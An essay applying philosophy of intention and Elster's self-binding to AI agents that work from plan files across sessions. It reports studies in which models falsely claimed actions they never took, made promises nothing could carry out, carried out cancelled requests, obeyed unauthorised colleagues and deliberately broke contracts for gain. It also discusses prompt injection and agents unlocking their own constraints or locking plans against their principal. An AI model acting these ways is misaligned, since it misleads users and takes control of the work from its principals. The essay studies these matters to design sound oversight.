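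A more serious objection is that the second intention seems no safer than the first. John Maier and Sarah Paul raised this objection, and Liberman developed it into an argument. Suppose you have resolved to switch off the television and write.

1. Temptation makes it appear that you have a reason of a certain strength to watch another episode.
2. You can't rationally watch it while intending to write, so the only acceptable way to watch it is to give up that intention. The apparent reason now supports giving it up, with the same strength.
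3. You also intend not to reconsider, so you can't rationally give up the intention to write without dropping that intention as well. The apparent reason supports this too, again with the same strength.

So whatever would have overcome a simple intention will overcome the pair. Holton replies that willpower, a skill or perhaps a separate faculty, holds the resolution in place. Using it takes effort, and it lets a person keep a resolution even when the contrary desire is stronger than any desire to be resolute. His evidence came from experiments in which exercising self-control seemed to use something up. People who had made themselves eat radishes when they could have had chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. That evidence now looks much weaker, because a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no such effect. Holton's reply could survive without it, since it needs only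 the familiar fact that people can sometimes, with effort, refuse to reopen a question.

But it doesn't explain why anyone under temptation would keep making the effort. Liberman proposes replacing the second intention with a desire, which temptation might not undermine in the same way. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that neither version works, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that the reasons behind the second intention or desire will not be enough.

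The objection is a particular problem for a plan file, because both intentions would be lines of text. An agent that has convinced itself during a session to skip comparing the records can easily dismiss another line against reconsidering that step. Unless training has given the model a settled tendency to respect such lines, it has nothing like willpower, and a designer might prefer a check that runs outside the model.

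### Earlier and later selves

In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (2010), Luca Ferrero argues that someone who acts on a past decision normally treats the memory of it, "or any other reliable record of it", as a stand-in for the decision they would reach by deliberating now. On this account, the past decision looks more like work already done for the later self than a defence against it.

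The record supplies what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a protected reason, which combines a reason to do something with a reason to disregard other considerations. It saves the trouble of weighing those considerations again. It doesn't alter their weight, so if the person comes to doubt the record or the decision, they can set it aside and deliberate from scratch. According to Ferrero, a person can rely on a past decision when all of the following hold:

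- the earlier self was fit to decide, and not, for example, irrational at the time;
- the person is in no better position to deliberate now than then;
- the earlier self decided from the standpoint that the person has now, meaning the same basic values and concerns;
- the person can reasonably expect that they would reach the same conclusion now, if they deliberated in conditions as good as the earlier ones and free of any present defect of rationality.

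The last condition is how the account deals with temptation. A person too nervous or distracted to think well should be guided by what they would conclude at their best, which may be what they concluded last week.

### When a later session should defer to the file

This account fits an agent's sessions rather well, because the file records a decision but the context behind it is gone. Suppose the shop's agent spent most of session one reading the code of all eight programs before deciding to switch them one at a time. In session four, its context window contains the decision and its one-line reason but none of the code. If the agent decided again from the file alone, it would be using a small fraction of the evidence it had in session one. It is in a worse position to deliberate, so it should normally defer to the earlier decision. Ferrero argues more generally that people need the division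 of labour most when their conditions for thinking have got worse.

A later session can also be the better judge. When session three learned that the host forbids step four, it knew more than session one had and was right to drop the step. The shopkeeper might also have moved the job to a more capable model between sessions. The newer model could then reasonably re-examine difficult decisions that the older one made, if it could also recover the evidence. But neither change makes the later session a better judge of everything in the file. Learning about the host's rule, for example, did not make session three a better judge of how to design the new tables.

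New information doesn't always put a later session in a better position to decide. Ferrero points out that people often close a question before all the relevant considerations are in, knowing that more will turn up. For example, a log might read "Batches of 1,000 records; did not test other sizes, because speed hardly matters here." If a later session finds that batches of 2,000 are slightly quicker, session one had already allowed for that possibility. Without the reason in the entry, the later session could not tell whether it had. Recorded reasons matter as much for this as for judging whether a decision was sound.

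A session may reread a logged decision, think it through and find that it would now choose differently. By then it has already reconsidered, but it can still treat the earlier conclusion as evidence. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) treats such a clash as a disagreement between two selves, and suggests that the disagreement can sometimes make it irrational to act on the later judgement. Before the shop's agent overrules session one, it should therefore look for whatever session one might have seen, perhaps by rereading the code of the programs concerned. Agreement between sessions deserves less trust than agreement between two people, since two runs of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

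Ferrero and Bratman differ on arbitrary choices. The agent chose to switch the stock program first, although the newsletter program would have done equally well. Bratman would say that this choice settled the question. For Ferrero, a choice between equally good options has no authority until someone has taken a step that depends on it. If nobody has begun work on the stock program or told a colleague to expect it first, the agent can start with the newsletter program in session four without doing anything wrong.

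He also warns against accepting past decisions uncritically. If the shopkeeper asks why the agent is switching programs one at a time, "because the file has it that way" is not a good enough answer. The agent should be able to give the reason, or check whether there is one. It also has to consider whether the record is accurate. People can usually trust their memory of having decided something, but another program could have changed the line in the agent's file.

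### Resolve and a principal's instructions

None of these theories gives an agent a reason to resist its principal. A resolution is meant to defeat the agent's own later inclinations, and an instruction from the shopkeeper isn't one of them. Suppose the plan contains the line "Switch programs one at a time, even when the last few look simple." In session five, the agent notices that the last three programs are very simple and is inclined, so to speak, to switch them together. The line was written for this situation. If the shopkeeper instead rewrites step five so that every program switches on Sunday night, the agent's task has changed, and accepting the change isn't weakness of will in Holton's sense.

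Bratman's condition leads to the same conclusion, because the shopkeeper owns the shop and is the one who will regret a bad Sunday night. If the agent predicts that regret, it has a good reason to warn the shopkeeper beforehand. But the condition covers only when planners may discount their own passing preferences, so it doesn't entitle the agent to discount the shopkeeper's.

Ferrero contrasts decisions with commands. A past decision has authority only if the person can expect to agree with it now, but a command can be binding because whoever gives it has the right to give it, even if the recipient would have chosen otherwise. So the shopkeeper's new step five, unlike the agent's own logged decision, doesn't need the agent's agreement to be binding.

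An agent could still confuse its own second thoughts with the shopkeeper's messages, because both reach the model as text that favours leaving the plan. The risk is greater if the resolution is worded too broadly. An agent that reads "Do not let anything change this decision" might treat the shopkeeper's good argument for a Sunday switch as another temptation to resist. It would be safer to write "Switch programs one at a time, even when the last few look simple, unless the shopkeeper changes this."

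## Elster's theory of self-binding

A resolution is only a state of mind, and the temptation it is meant to resist can undo it. Jon Elster's theory of self-binding describes people who don't rely on their later state of mind. They change the outside world beforehand to make the tempting choice impossible, or at least slower or more expensive.

Elster's model for self-binding is the episode in the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears, so that he can listen while they row past. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) explains how Elster used the story in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Elster thought that Ulysses was neither fully rational, since a fully rational person would not need ropes, nor helpless against his desires. Ulysses was weak and knew it, and he found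 an indirect way to achieve what a rational person achieves directly. Elster regarded self-binding, which he also calls precommitment, as the main way to do this.

### Five conditions

Elster did not offer a strict definition in 1979, but gave five conditions that an act of self-binding has to meet:

1. The person makes one choice now in order to make it more likely that they will make another choice later.
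2. If the earlier choice changes the options available later, it does more than add to them.
3. The earlier choice works by setting up a causal process in the outside world.
4. The earlier choice meets less inner resistance than the later one would have met without it.
5. The person does something, rather than leaving something undone.

Ulysses meets all five of Elster's conditions. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he will still be on the ship when it has passed the Sirens. The ropes, which are outside his mind, remove the option of jumping overboard. Giving the order is easy before the song starts, whereas resisting the song would be close to impossible.

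Elster's conditions exclude many acts that resemble self-binding. A smoker who throws away their cigarettes to quit is binding themselves, but one who accidentally leaves them at home is not, and neither is someone who merely saves money to have more choices next year. The requirement of an outside process excludes what Elster called "decisions to decide", in which people simply steel themselves. He thought these usually have little effect, because someone who has often failed before should expect to fail again. Exercising to build willpower does not help a smoker if getting to the gym takes as much willpower as quitting.

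The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron questioned Elster's requirement of an outside causal process with the example of a drinker who hands a friend the car keys. The arrangement depends on the friend's judgement at midnight, which is hardly a causal mechanism. The friend might have to decide, for instance, whether to return the keys if the drinker's child falls ill and nobody else at the party can drive. Rothwell replies that losing control over the keys is the purpose of the arrangement, and that a bad outcome doesn't make it any less a precommitment. Ulysses' rowers were in the friend's position, since they could have untied him.

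It is also unclear how strict self-binding has to be. Rothwell sometimes takes Elster to require that the unwanted act become impossible, but Elster's own examples from 1979 are looser. A smoker who goes for a long walk in the mountains can't get cigarettes. One who tells friends about giving up can still smoke, but no longer "without any sarcastic comments". Elster thought that adding consequences in this way was among the most useful methods in everyday life, because making an act impossible is often impractical or demands too great a sacrifice.

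By these conditions, an AI agent's plan file is a borderline case. The file is outside the model, and the scaffold feeds its text to the next session, so writing down a decision makes that session more likely to carry it out. But the file changes only what the next session knows. That session has the same options as before, and none of them is harder to take. Elster did list controlling one's own information among the methods of imperfect rationality, but a written reminder would have done little to keep Ulysses from the Sirens.

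### Reasons for self-binding

Elster returned to self-binding in *Ulysses Unbound*, where he separates people's reasons for it from the devices they use. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the book's first chapter, lists passion, changes of preference and two kinds of inconsistency over time among the reasons. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) points out that the same thing can be both a reason and a device. For example, people bind themselves against anger, but also to anger, to get their way.

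In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) illustrates passion with the heroine of Madame de Lafayette's novel *La Princesse de Clèves*. She leaves the court to avoid a man she loves, and stays away even after her husband's death, because she knows circumstances can change the firmest resolution.

People also bind themselves for strategic reasons. A commander who burns the bridge behind his army may want the enemy to see that he cannot retreat, though he may also fear that he will lose his nerve. The supplier whose threat failed Gauthier's test could also bind itself strategically by signing a contract that made backing down more expensive than carrying out the threat.

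Preferences can also reverse merely because time passes. This happens under hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and then more gradually. A simple version is

value = amount ÷ (1 + delay in days)

Suppose you can have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13.

| Judged on | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| day 0 | 50 ÷ 11 ≈ 4.5 | 100 ÷ 14 ≈ 7.1 |
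| day 8 | 50 ÷ 3 ≈ 16.7 | 100 ÷ 6 ≈ 16.7 |
| day 10 | 50 ÷ 1 = 50 | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 |

Until day 8 you prefer to wait for the 100, and after that you prefer the 50, even though you have learned nothing new. Someone who discounts at a constant rate never reverses preference this way. If each day of delay took 10% off a reward's value, the 100 would be worth about 1.46 times as much as the 50 on every day up to the tenth.

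Foreseeing the reversal doesn't necessarily help. In one of Elster's examples, a bottle of wine would give 2.75 units of pleasure this year, 5 next year and 9 the year after. By the same formula, with delays in years, these are now worth 2.75, 2.5 and 3, so the best plan is to wait two years. But next year the comparison will be 5 against 4.5, and the owner will open the bottle. An owner who doesn't foresee this gets 5, while one who does knows they won't wait until the third year, compares 2.75 with 2.5, and drinks the wine now. Asking the seller to store the bottle until the third year would give the owner 9.

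### Devices

Elster's devices for resisting early rewards include removing the tempting option, attaching a penalty to it, adding a premium to the alternative and imposing a delay. The table applies each to the choice between 50 and 100, as judged on day 10, with illustrative figures.

| Device | Applied to the example | Early sum | Later sum | One of Elster's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | the 50 is no longer on offer | none | 25 | a Christmas savings club that allows no early withdrawals |
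| Penalty | taking the 50 costs 30 on the spot | 20 | 25 | authorising a dentist to charge double for a missed appointment |
| Premium | the 100 becomes 220 | 50 | 55 | a savings account with a high interest rate |
| Delay | the 50 arrives three days after you ask for it | 12.5 | 25 | investments that take time to sell |

The timing of a penalty also matters. If the penalty of 30 were due thirty days later, it would weigh less than 1 on day 10, and you would take the early sum.

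A person can also avoid whatever sets off the craving. The right device depends on the reason for using it, as Elster shows with two diners who eat too much dessert. A diner tempted by the sight of the dessert trolley should find a restaurant without one, while a diner who discounts hyperbolically does better at a restaurant where customers order dessert at the start of the meal.

Many self-binding devices need help from someone whom the person cannot simply overrule. Samuel Taylor Coleridge hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops, where he bought opium. When the man tried to stop him, Coleridge said that a shocking emergency had arisen, that his earlier instructions no longer mattered, and that he would sue for assault. Organisations are usually more reliable, but only if their rules oblige them to enforce the commitment. A Norwegian law lets people commit themselves irrevocably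 to three weeks in a psychiatric institution. Elster thinks it fails because the doctors have the right to keep such patients but no duty to do so.

Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Devices*, distinguish soft commitments, which have only psychological costs, from hard ones, which have real costs. They call for more research on whether hard commitments benefit people who are not fully rational. Two trials in the Philippines bear on that question.

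### Trials of savings accounts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin randomly assigned 1,777 current or former clients of a small bank on Mindanao to three groups and then surveyed them. Clients in one group could open an account that locked their money until a date they chose or until their savings reached an amount they chose. Another group received a visit encouraging them to save in ordinary accounts, and a control group received no visit. The locked account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. Even so, 202 of the 710 clients offered the account (28%) opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed a preference reversal were more likely to do so.

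After twelve months, average savings in the group assigned to the offer, including clients who turned the account down, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group. The difference equaled about 81% of the offer group's earlier balances, but it was significant only at the 10% level. The advantage over the group that received encouragement alone was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for the share of clients whose savings grew, which a few large savers cannot distort. That share was about 10 percentage points higher in the offer group than in the control group and about 6 points higher than in the encouragement group.

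The locked account restricted withdrawals but did not require deposits, and about half of the accounts received nothing after the opening balance. Only 6 of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount reached it within the year.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a stricter account, also on Mindanao. All 913 participants received an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it and a personal savings plan. John offered a random half of them an account that required fixed deposits every one or two weeks. Clients set their own penalty for default, which went to charity. A quarter were offered the locked account from the earlier trial, and the rest served as a control group. By the date each person had set as a goal, an average of 130 days later, savings were 429 pesos higher in the group offered the instalment account than in the control group. The locked account raised savings by 148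 pesos.

Many clients lost money, which the average does not show. Of the 27% who opened the instalment account, 55% defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the client opened the account, so most defaulters had saved very little.

Most clients either stopped at once or finished the plan, whereas bad luck would have spread the defaults out over time. John's explanation is that many clients knew they had trouble saving but underestimated how much, and so chose penalties that were too small. In the earlier example, if the penalty for taking the 50 is 10, you compare 40 with 25 on day 10, take the early sum anyway, and end up with less than if you had never bound yourself. Only a penalty above 25 would make you wait. By John's measure, the clients who best understood their own impatience were less likely to open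 the account, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less often.

John acknowledges that default does not always harm people, because they may gain something from trying. But similar problems appear in other studies. In a trial that John reviews, smokers could deposit money that they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test after six months. The offer raised the rate of quitting by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who accepted it failed the test. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that promotes such trials, reviewed evaluations of 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

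The same mistake is possible with an AI agent, since a penalty or check that looks strong enough when someone sets it up may not keep a later session to the plan. The agent's designer can at least test this beforehand by running the agent many times.

### Constitutions

In 1979 Elster also applied the theory to societies. He thought policy would keep changing direction if voters could recall their representatives at any time, so one could interpret periodic elections as the electorate's protection against its own impulsiveness. The idea of a nation binding itself was already familiar. In 1871 the American senator John Potter Stockton had described constitutions as chains that people put on in their sane moments so that they would not kill themselves in a frenzy.

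By 2000 Elster considered this a mistake. The preface to *Ulysses Unbound* credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and adds that even Ulysses put wax in his rowers' ears.

A constitution lets majorities bind minorities, and lets the people who wrote it bind later generations who had no say. Elster argues that a person has a part that plans for the whole and can restrain the rest, but no group in a society has a similar claim to speak for everyone. A society also has little outside itself to hold it to its commitments. Bodies such as the International Monetary Fund can penalize a country for breaking a commitment, but they can't prevent it from doing so.

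The founders of a constitution may also be no calmer than the people they want to restrain. Constitutions typically date from turbulent times, although the traditional claim, which Elster (2003) discusses in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, is that precommitment is a calm decision made to prevent impassioned ones. In September 1789 Adrien Duquesnoy, a member of the French constituent assembly, wrote in his journal that the majority would never vote for two chambers because feelings were running too high. He thought a single chamber could have terrible effects in such an impetuous nation.

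Rothwell thinks Elster retreated too far. She argues that people can have commitments they did not choose, and that a constitution can bind without making anything physically impossible, much as the threat of sarcastic comments constrains a smoker.

Seip's remark is a useful test of whether an agent is binding itself or someone else. When the shop's first session fixes something that the fourth cannot change, the relation between the sessions is somewhere between that of one person's earlier and later selves and that of two generations of citizens. A check that the shopkeeper imposes on the agent is not self-binding, and the shopkeeper's authority over the work justifies it. An agent that locked its plan against the shopkeeper would be binding its principal, even if it described the lock as a way to keep itself to the plan.

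### The cost of lost flexibility

The title of Elster's 2003 article is a warning against closing off options too early. His discussion of constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* shows why this problem has no easy solution. A constitution that nobody can amend might prevent a sensible response to a crisis and become a "suicide pact". But a constitution that is easy to amend may not prevent the self-destructive acts it was meant to stop. Coleridge's hired man had the same difficulty, because he could not tell a real emergency from an invented one.

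Inner rules can be just as rigid. Elster used to cycle home up a steep hill, and when tempted to get off and walk he told himself that if he gave in today he would give in every day. Treating many choices as one can change which reward is worth more. By the formula above, a reward of 3 now beats a reward of 10 in three days, which is worth 2.5. If the same choice will come up again in six days and you decide both together, the two smaller rewards are worth 3.43 and the two larger ones 3.5. Elster admits that the reasoning is false, since walking today would not force him to walk tomorrow. It can also make people too inflexible. Someone who believes that a single lapse will destroy the habit of brushing their teeth might walk five miles through a blizzard to buy a toothbrush.

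Self-binding can leave some flexibility by allowing exceptions that are hard to fake. The Philippine bank in the first trial released locked savings for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but only if the client produced a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official document.

A self-binding arrangement can also let people withdraw after a delay. At a cocaine addiction centre in Denver, doctors could write a letter to the state medical board confessing their drug use, and the centre would post the letter if they tested positive. They could cancel the arrangement with two weeks' notice, but if they withdrew the notice and later gave it again, the two weeks started over. Many gave notice, but all of them withdrew it before the two weeks ended. The rule would have released anyone whose wish to leave lasted two weeks, but it held those whose wish passed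 sooner.

### How an intention differs from a binding

*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) compares the two models with an example in which Ulysses is an office worker. On his way home to Penelope he will pass his favourite bar, the Sirens. He wants to go home now, but expects to prefer the bar once his friends call out to him. On Elster's theory, Ulysses has to do more than decide. He could change what he is able to do by taking a route that avoids the bar. On Bratman's theory, the decision itself changes what it is rational for him to do. He can still walk into the bar, but he should no longer consider it an option.

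Verbeek rejects the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's attempt to merge intention and self-binding, which holds that a genuine decision removes the other options. If that were true, anyone could cure weakness of will just by deciding. Nobody could criticise Ulysses for going to the bar against his decision, either, because going there would prove he had never really decided.

The difference between intention and self-binding matters most when the planner changes its mind. If session one of the shop's agent had fixed the plan so that no later session could alter it, session three would have been stuck with step four even after learning that the host forbids it. If the step is only an intention, the agent can drop it on learning this. But late in a long session, the agent may want to skip the final comparison of records for no good reason. An intention to run the comparison works only if the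 agent stands by it, whereas preventing the old database from shutting down until the comparison has run enforces the check even if the agent no longer agrees with it.

Ropes and checks work the same way whether a change of mind comes from a discovery or a temptation, so they suit cases in which the later judgement is predictably worse. Verbeek illustrates the opposite case with Mark, an 11-year-old who can't stand girls but has noticed that older boys come to like them. It would be silly for Mark to commit to avoiding girls forever, because he expects a real change in what is good for him and has no reason to distrust his older self's judgement.

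A binding also requires less of the agent it constrains. *Ulysses' will* counts the use of external constraints as self-control but not as willpower. Ulysses needed foresight to order the ropes, but once tied, they would have held a man with no intentions. It is debatable whether an AI agent has intentions in Bratman's sense, but a check on shutting down the database works whether or not it does.

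## Binding an agent through files, checks and contracts

Suppose that in session one, before the shopkeeper has changed anything, somebody wants to make sure that later sessions switch the programs one at a time. They could do this in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Who binds whom | Could the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the plan: "Do not change step five" | An earlier session binds later ones, or the shopkeeper binds the agent | Yes, by deleting the line or ignoring it |
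| A read-only plan file | Whoever sets the permission binds every account that cannot reset it | Yes, if the agent's own account can reset the permission |
| A check in the scaffold that rejects any step outside the plan | Usually the shopkeeper, or the company that makes the scaffold, binds the agent | Only if it can edit the check or the plan that the check uses |
| A promise to a colleague that the programs will move one by one | The agent binds itself and, in practice, the shop | It can break the promise but not cancel it |

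The line in the plan makes nothing harder to do, so it is little more than what Elster called a decision to decide. *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article, raises the same puzzle about constitutions, since ropes held Ulysses but it is unclear what holds a political community to its own written rules.

Making the file read-only puts a constraint outside the model. But the account that owns a file can usually make it writable again, so an agent that locked its own file could unlock it with one command. The lock is more useful if only the shopkeeper's account can edit the file, because the agent in session four could not then have mistakenly "corrected" the shopkeeper's new step. Even so, the lock protects only the wording, and an agent can still switch all the programs at once without touching the file.

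A check in the scaffold controls what the agent does. It meets Elster's conditions for self-binding if the agent arranges the check and then cannot remove it, for example because the agent asked the shopkeeper in session one to install it under a separate account. More often the shopkeeper or the scaffold's maker imposes the check, which is binding by others, as in Elster's account of constitutions.

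A promise works through its consequences, and Elster accepted this as a form of self-binding. But here the consequences fall mostly on the shop. A colleague's sarcastic comments would mean little to a session that starts with an empty context window, but the shopkeeper has to go on working with the colleague.

### What an agent needs binding against

The people Elster describes bind themselves against passion, changes of preference and inconsistency over time. It isn't clear that an AI agent has passions, but several things can lead it away from a sound plan.

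The text an agent reads while it works is the closest parallel to the Sirens. Web pages, emails and error messages reach the model in the same form as its instructions, so an attacker can plant commands in them, a technique known as prompt injection. Binding the agent beforehand makes sense here because the later session may not recognise the text as an attack. *Ulysses Revisited* lists a device that also makes sense here, keeping oneself from knowing that an option exists. For example, an agent with no access to email while it moves the records cannot read a planted email.

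Losing context is a different problem from temptation, because the agent forgets. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in a simulated company chat with 1,440 scripted episodes. In each episode, a team member asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. In most episodes, somebody then tries to cancel the request, and other messages follow before the condition is met. When the requester cancelled directly, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still went ahead in 69% of runs. In the transcripts, it acknowledges the cancellation and then books the room a few turns later. Binding such an agent would not help, since it would hold the agent to a promise it should have dropped. The agent needs a better record of what has happened.

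Having a new model read an old plan is more like a change of preference, and the results of Wei and colleagues suggest how large the change could be. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model from the same family, never carried out a promise after the requester had cancelled it directly. But messages from people with no authority to cancel a promise raised its rate of dropping promises by 33 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the smaller model. A warning written for one model's lapses may therefore not cover the lapses of its successor.

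### Promises with nothing behind them

A promise cannot bind an agent if nothing can carry it out. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied such promises in *Empty Commitments*, such as a chatbot's promise to send a reminder tomorrow when it will not run again until the user writes. They gave four small open models 293 requests for later action and varied what the agents could do. Some had no tools, some had tools that could not help with later action, and others had a scheduler, memory that lasts between sessions, or a way to pass requests to a human team.

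With no tools and no information about their situation, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made a promise that nothing could carry out in 37.2% and reported an action that had never happened in 8.7%. The automated checker that judged the replies sometimes raised false alarms, and after allowing for these, Tang and colleagues put the failure rate at no less than 31.5%. The far more capable GPT-6.1 Sol failed only 4.4% of the time, mostly because it told users what it could not do, though it was also the judge.

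A scheduler lowered the small models' failure rate to 14.8%, but for 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call, the models promised the reminder and never set it. In Elster's terms, the tool call starts a causal process outside the agent. If the shop's agent tells the colleague that it will send a warning on Saturday, but no session is due to run that day, it has not bound itself.

Telling the models what they could not do between messages cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference once they had a scheduler. With a scheduler, firm instructions to set the reminder or decline reduced failures by 4.4 points and increased wrongful refusals by 8.8. Running the checker on each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones worked better, reducing failures by 12.5 points and increasing wrongful refusals by only 0.8. The rewriting made the replies honest,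 but it did not set any reminders.

### Contracts that agents break when it pays

An agent that can keep an agreement may still choose not to. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play the customer or the supplier in a simulated eleven-week catering contract, in which weeks of payment alternated with weeks of production. To separate keeping a contract from negotiating one, they supplied 180 ready-made contracts and ran 4,860 games. The other party was a program that, in the main comparison, kept the contract for as long as the model did.

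Against this cooperative partner, the models broke the contract in between 16% and 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. Like Kavka's millionaire on the afternoon of the toxin, it already had the benefit and only the burden remained. It gained 366 on average, compared with 344 for a program that kept its contracts.

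The models kept breaking contracts even when a careful player could have met the terms 95% of the time, so difficult terms do not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' as deliberate.

The game's set-up explains more of the breaches, because the models were told to maximise their own gains and could not renegotiate. When a Claude Opus 5 supplier's ingredients came to cost more than the remaining payments, it could only deliver at a loss or break the contract. A real supplier would probably have asked the customer to renegotiate. When the prompt forbade the models to break the contract first, or described repeated dealings with the same partner, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. So the models kept to an operator's instruction much more reliably than to the contract itself. With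 both additions, however, the suppliers earned substantially less than the program that kept its contracts.

### A proof for every tool call

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose an arrangement that does not depend on the agent's willingness to comply. The parties write their agreement as a formal contract, a set of conditions that must hold at every moment. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which controls the tools and holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or a passport. With each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call respects the conditions, and a small program checks the proof before anything runs. If the proof fails, the agent gets an error message and can try something else. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, while the program only has to check it, which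 is easy.

Write *C* for the contract's conditions and *v* for what the agent can see. Part of the true state of affairs, *s*, may be hidden from it. Slightly simplified, the agent has to prove that

for every state *s* that looks like *v* and satisfies *C*, every state that the call could lead to also satisfies *C*.

Suppose the shop's contract has one condition, that the old database stays on until the new one holds every record. Late in a long session, the agent tries to shut the old database down. It last compared the two an hour ago and found nothing missing. But some programs still write only to the old database, so a customer may have placed an order since then, and shutting down would lose it. The agent can't tell whether this has happened. The claim that shutdown is safe in every state that looks the same to the agent is therefore false, and no valid proof of it exists. The agent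 has to stop the writes and compare again before it can prove that the shutdown is safe.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for as long as the contract runs, whatever the agent does. This includes hostile agents and agents that planted text has misled. In their worked example, an email asks for a traveller's passport at an unapproved address, and the Airlock rejects the call without needing to detect the attack. The result rests on seven assumptions:

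- the checking program accepts only valid proofs;
- the formal descriptions of the tools cover everything that can happen while a tool runs;
- the Airlock's own control program starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it there between calls;
- the Airlock runs as designed;
- the agent has no other way to act on the world;
- the contract's records remain a true description of the world;
- the conditions are enough to give the protection that the parties want.

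None of these concerns the agent's motives. But a contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, and the Airlock would enforce that flawed contract as strictly as a correct one. The proposal is also untested in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough and whether people can write contracts that capture what they mean.

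The contract's most useful feature for a written plan is that it restricts results. The check in the table blocks any method missing from the plan, so it would have stopped the agent from replacing step four until somebody amended the file. A contract condition about lost records lets the agent change steps four and five any number of times.

### Who may revise the plan

A check that compares each step with the plan is useless if anybody can edit the plan. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. An agent likewise has to decide which to trust when an instruction contradicts its plan file.

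Wei and colleagues propose that only the person to whom an agent made a promise, or someone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy, can release the agent from it. A manager's rank alone does not entitle them to cancel a promise that the agent made to Alice, but a junior colleague whom Alice left in charge can cancel it. A second-hand report that Alice has cancelled is only evidence, so the agent should ask her.

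Without instructions on who may cancel a promise, capable models readily broke the rule. When a colleague with no authority to cancel a promise did so anyway, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it in 83% of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89%. When the requester cancelled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs. A paragraph explaining who may cancel raised GPT-6.1 Sol's share of fully correct responses from 50% to 81%, but it did not stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises.

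A ledger, in which the agent recorded each promise and its current status, was much better at keeping agents from carrying out promises they had been released from. With it, Qwen3.5-9B carried out such promises in 6% of runs, down from 67%. But without the paragraph on who may cancel, the models also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel, in 42% to 85% of runs, and dropped more promises as a result. The chat was artificial and the replies were scripted, so rates in real offices may differ. Still, a plan file could easily have the same effect, leading an agent to follow whoever spoke last before it updated the file.

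The rule applies to plans if the agent knows to whom it owes each part. The shop's agent owes the whole job to the shopkeeper, who can revise any step. It may also owe the colleague a day's warning before the first program moves. The colleague can waive the warning, but that does not give them control of the date. The agent can change whatever the shopkeeper has left to it, such as the batch size. A comment it finds in the code has no authority over the plan, though it may contain a fact worth checking.

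These claims can conflict. If the shopkeeper moves the switch to tonight, the colleague loses the promised warning. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the shopkeeper's rank does not release the agent from that promise. But the shopkeeper sets the policy under which the agent makes promises, and could tell everyone in advance that those promises depend on the shop's plans. Without such a policy, the agent should probably accept the new date, remind the shopkeeper of the promise and tell the colleague immediately.

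A principal can also bind themselves through the agent. Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who observed that Ulysses' comrades were obeying him when they refused to untie him, and that kings tell their judges to disregard unlawful royal commands. Suppose the shopkeeper writes on Monday, "Do not shut down the old database before the comparison has run, even if I ask you to," and on Friday, impatient to finish, asks the agent to shut it down anyway. An agent that holds back is following Monday's instruction, not defending a plan of its own. But, like Coleridge's hired man, it may be unable to tell whether the shopkeeper is merely impatient or has a good new reason. The shopkeeper could avoid this problem by also saying on Monday how the ban can be lifted, perhaps by repeating the request a day later.

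### Bindings that outlast their reasons

If the shopkeeper can amend the plan, a check that blocks a sensible change, as it would have in session three, causes only a delay. The harm is more serious when the binding also shuts out the principal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that misunderstands its user's preferences and commits money to a project the user does not support. The stronger the commitment, the harder it is for the user to get the money back.

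Sometimes there is a good reason to deny the principal a veto. In the travel example, a family hires an agency's agent, and the Airlock holds 300 euros until the agent proves that it has confirmed the bookings and obtained the visa. The Airlock then pays without the family's approval, which protects the agency from a client who refuses to pay for finished work. But if the family had forgotten to require matching dates, it would have to pay for a useless trip. The shop's agent has no fee to protect, so this reason does not justify a lock that the shopkeeper cannot open.

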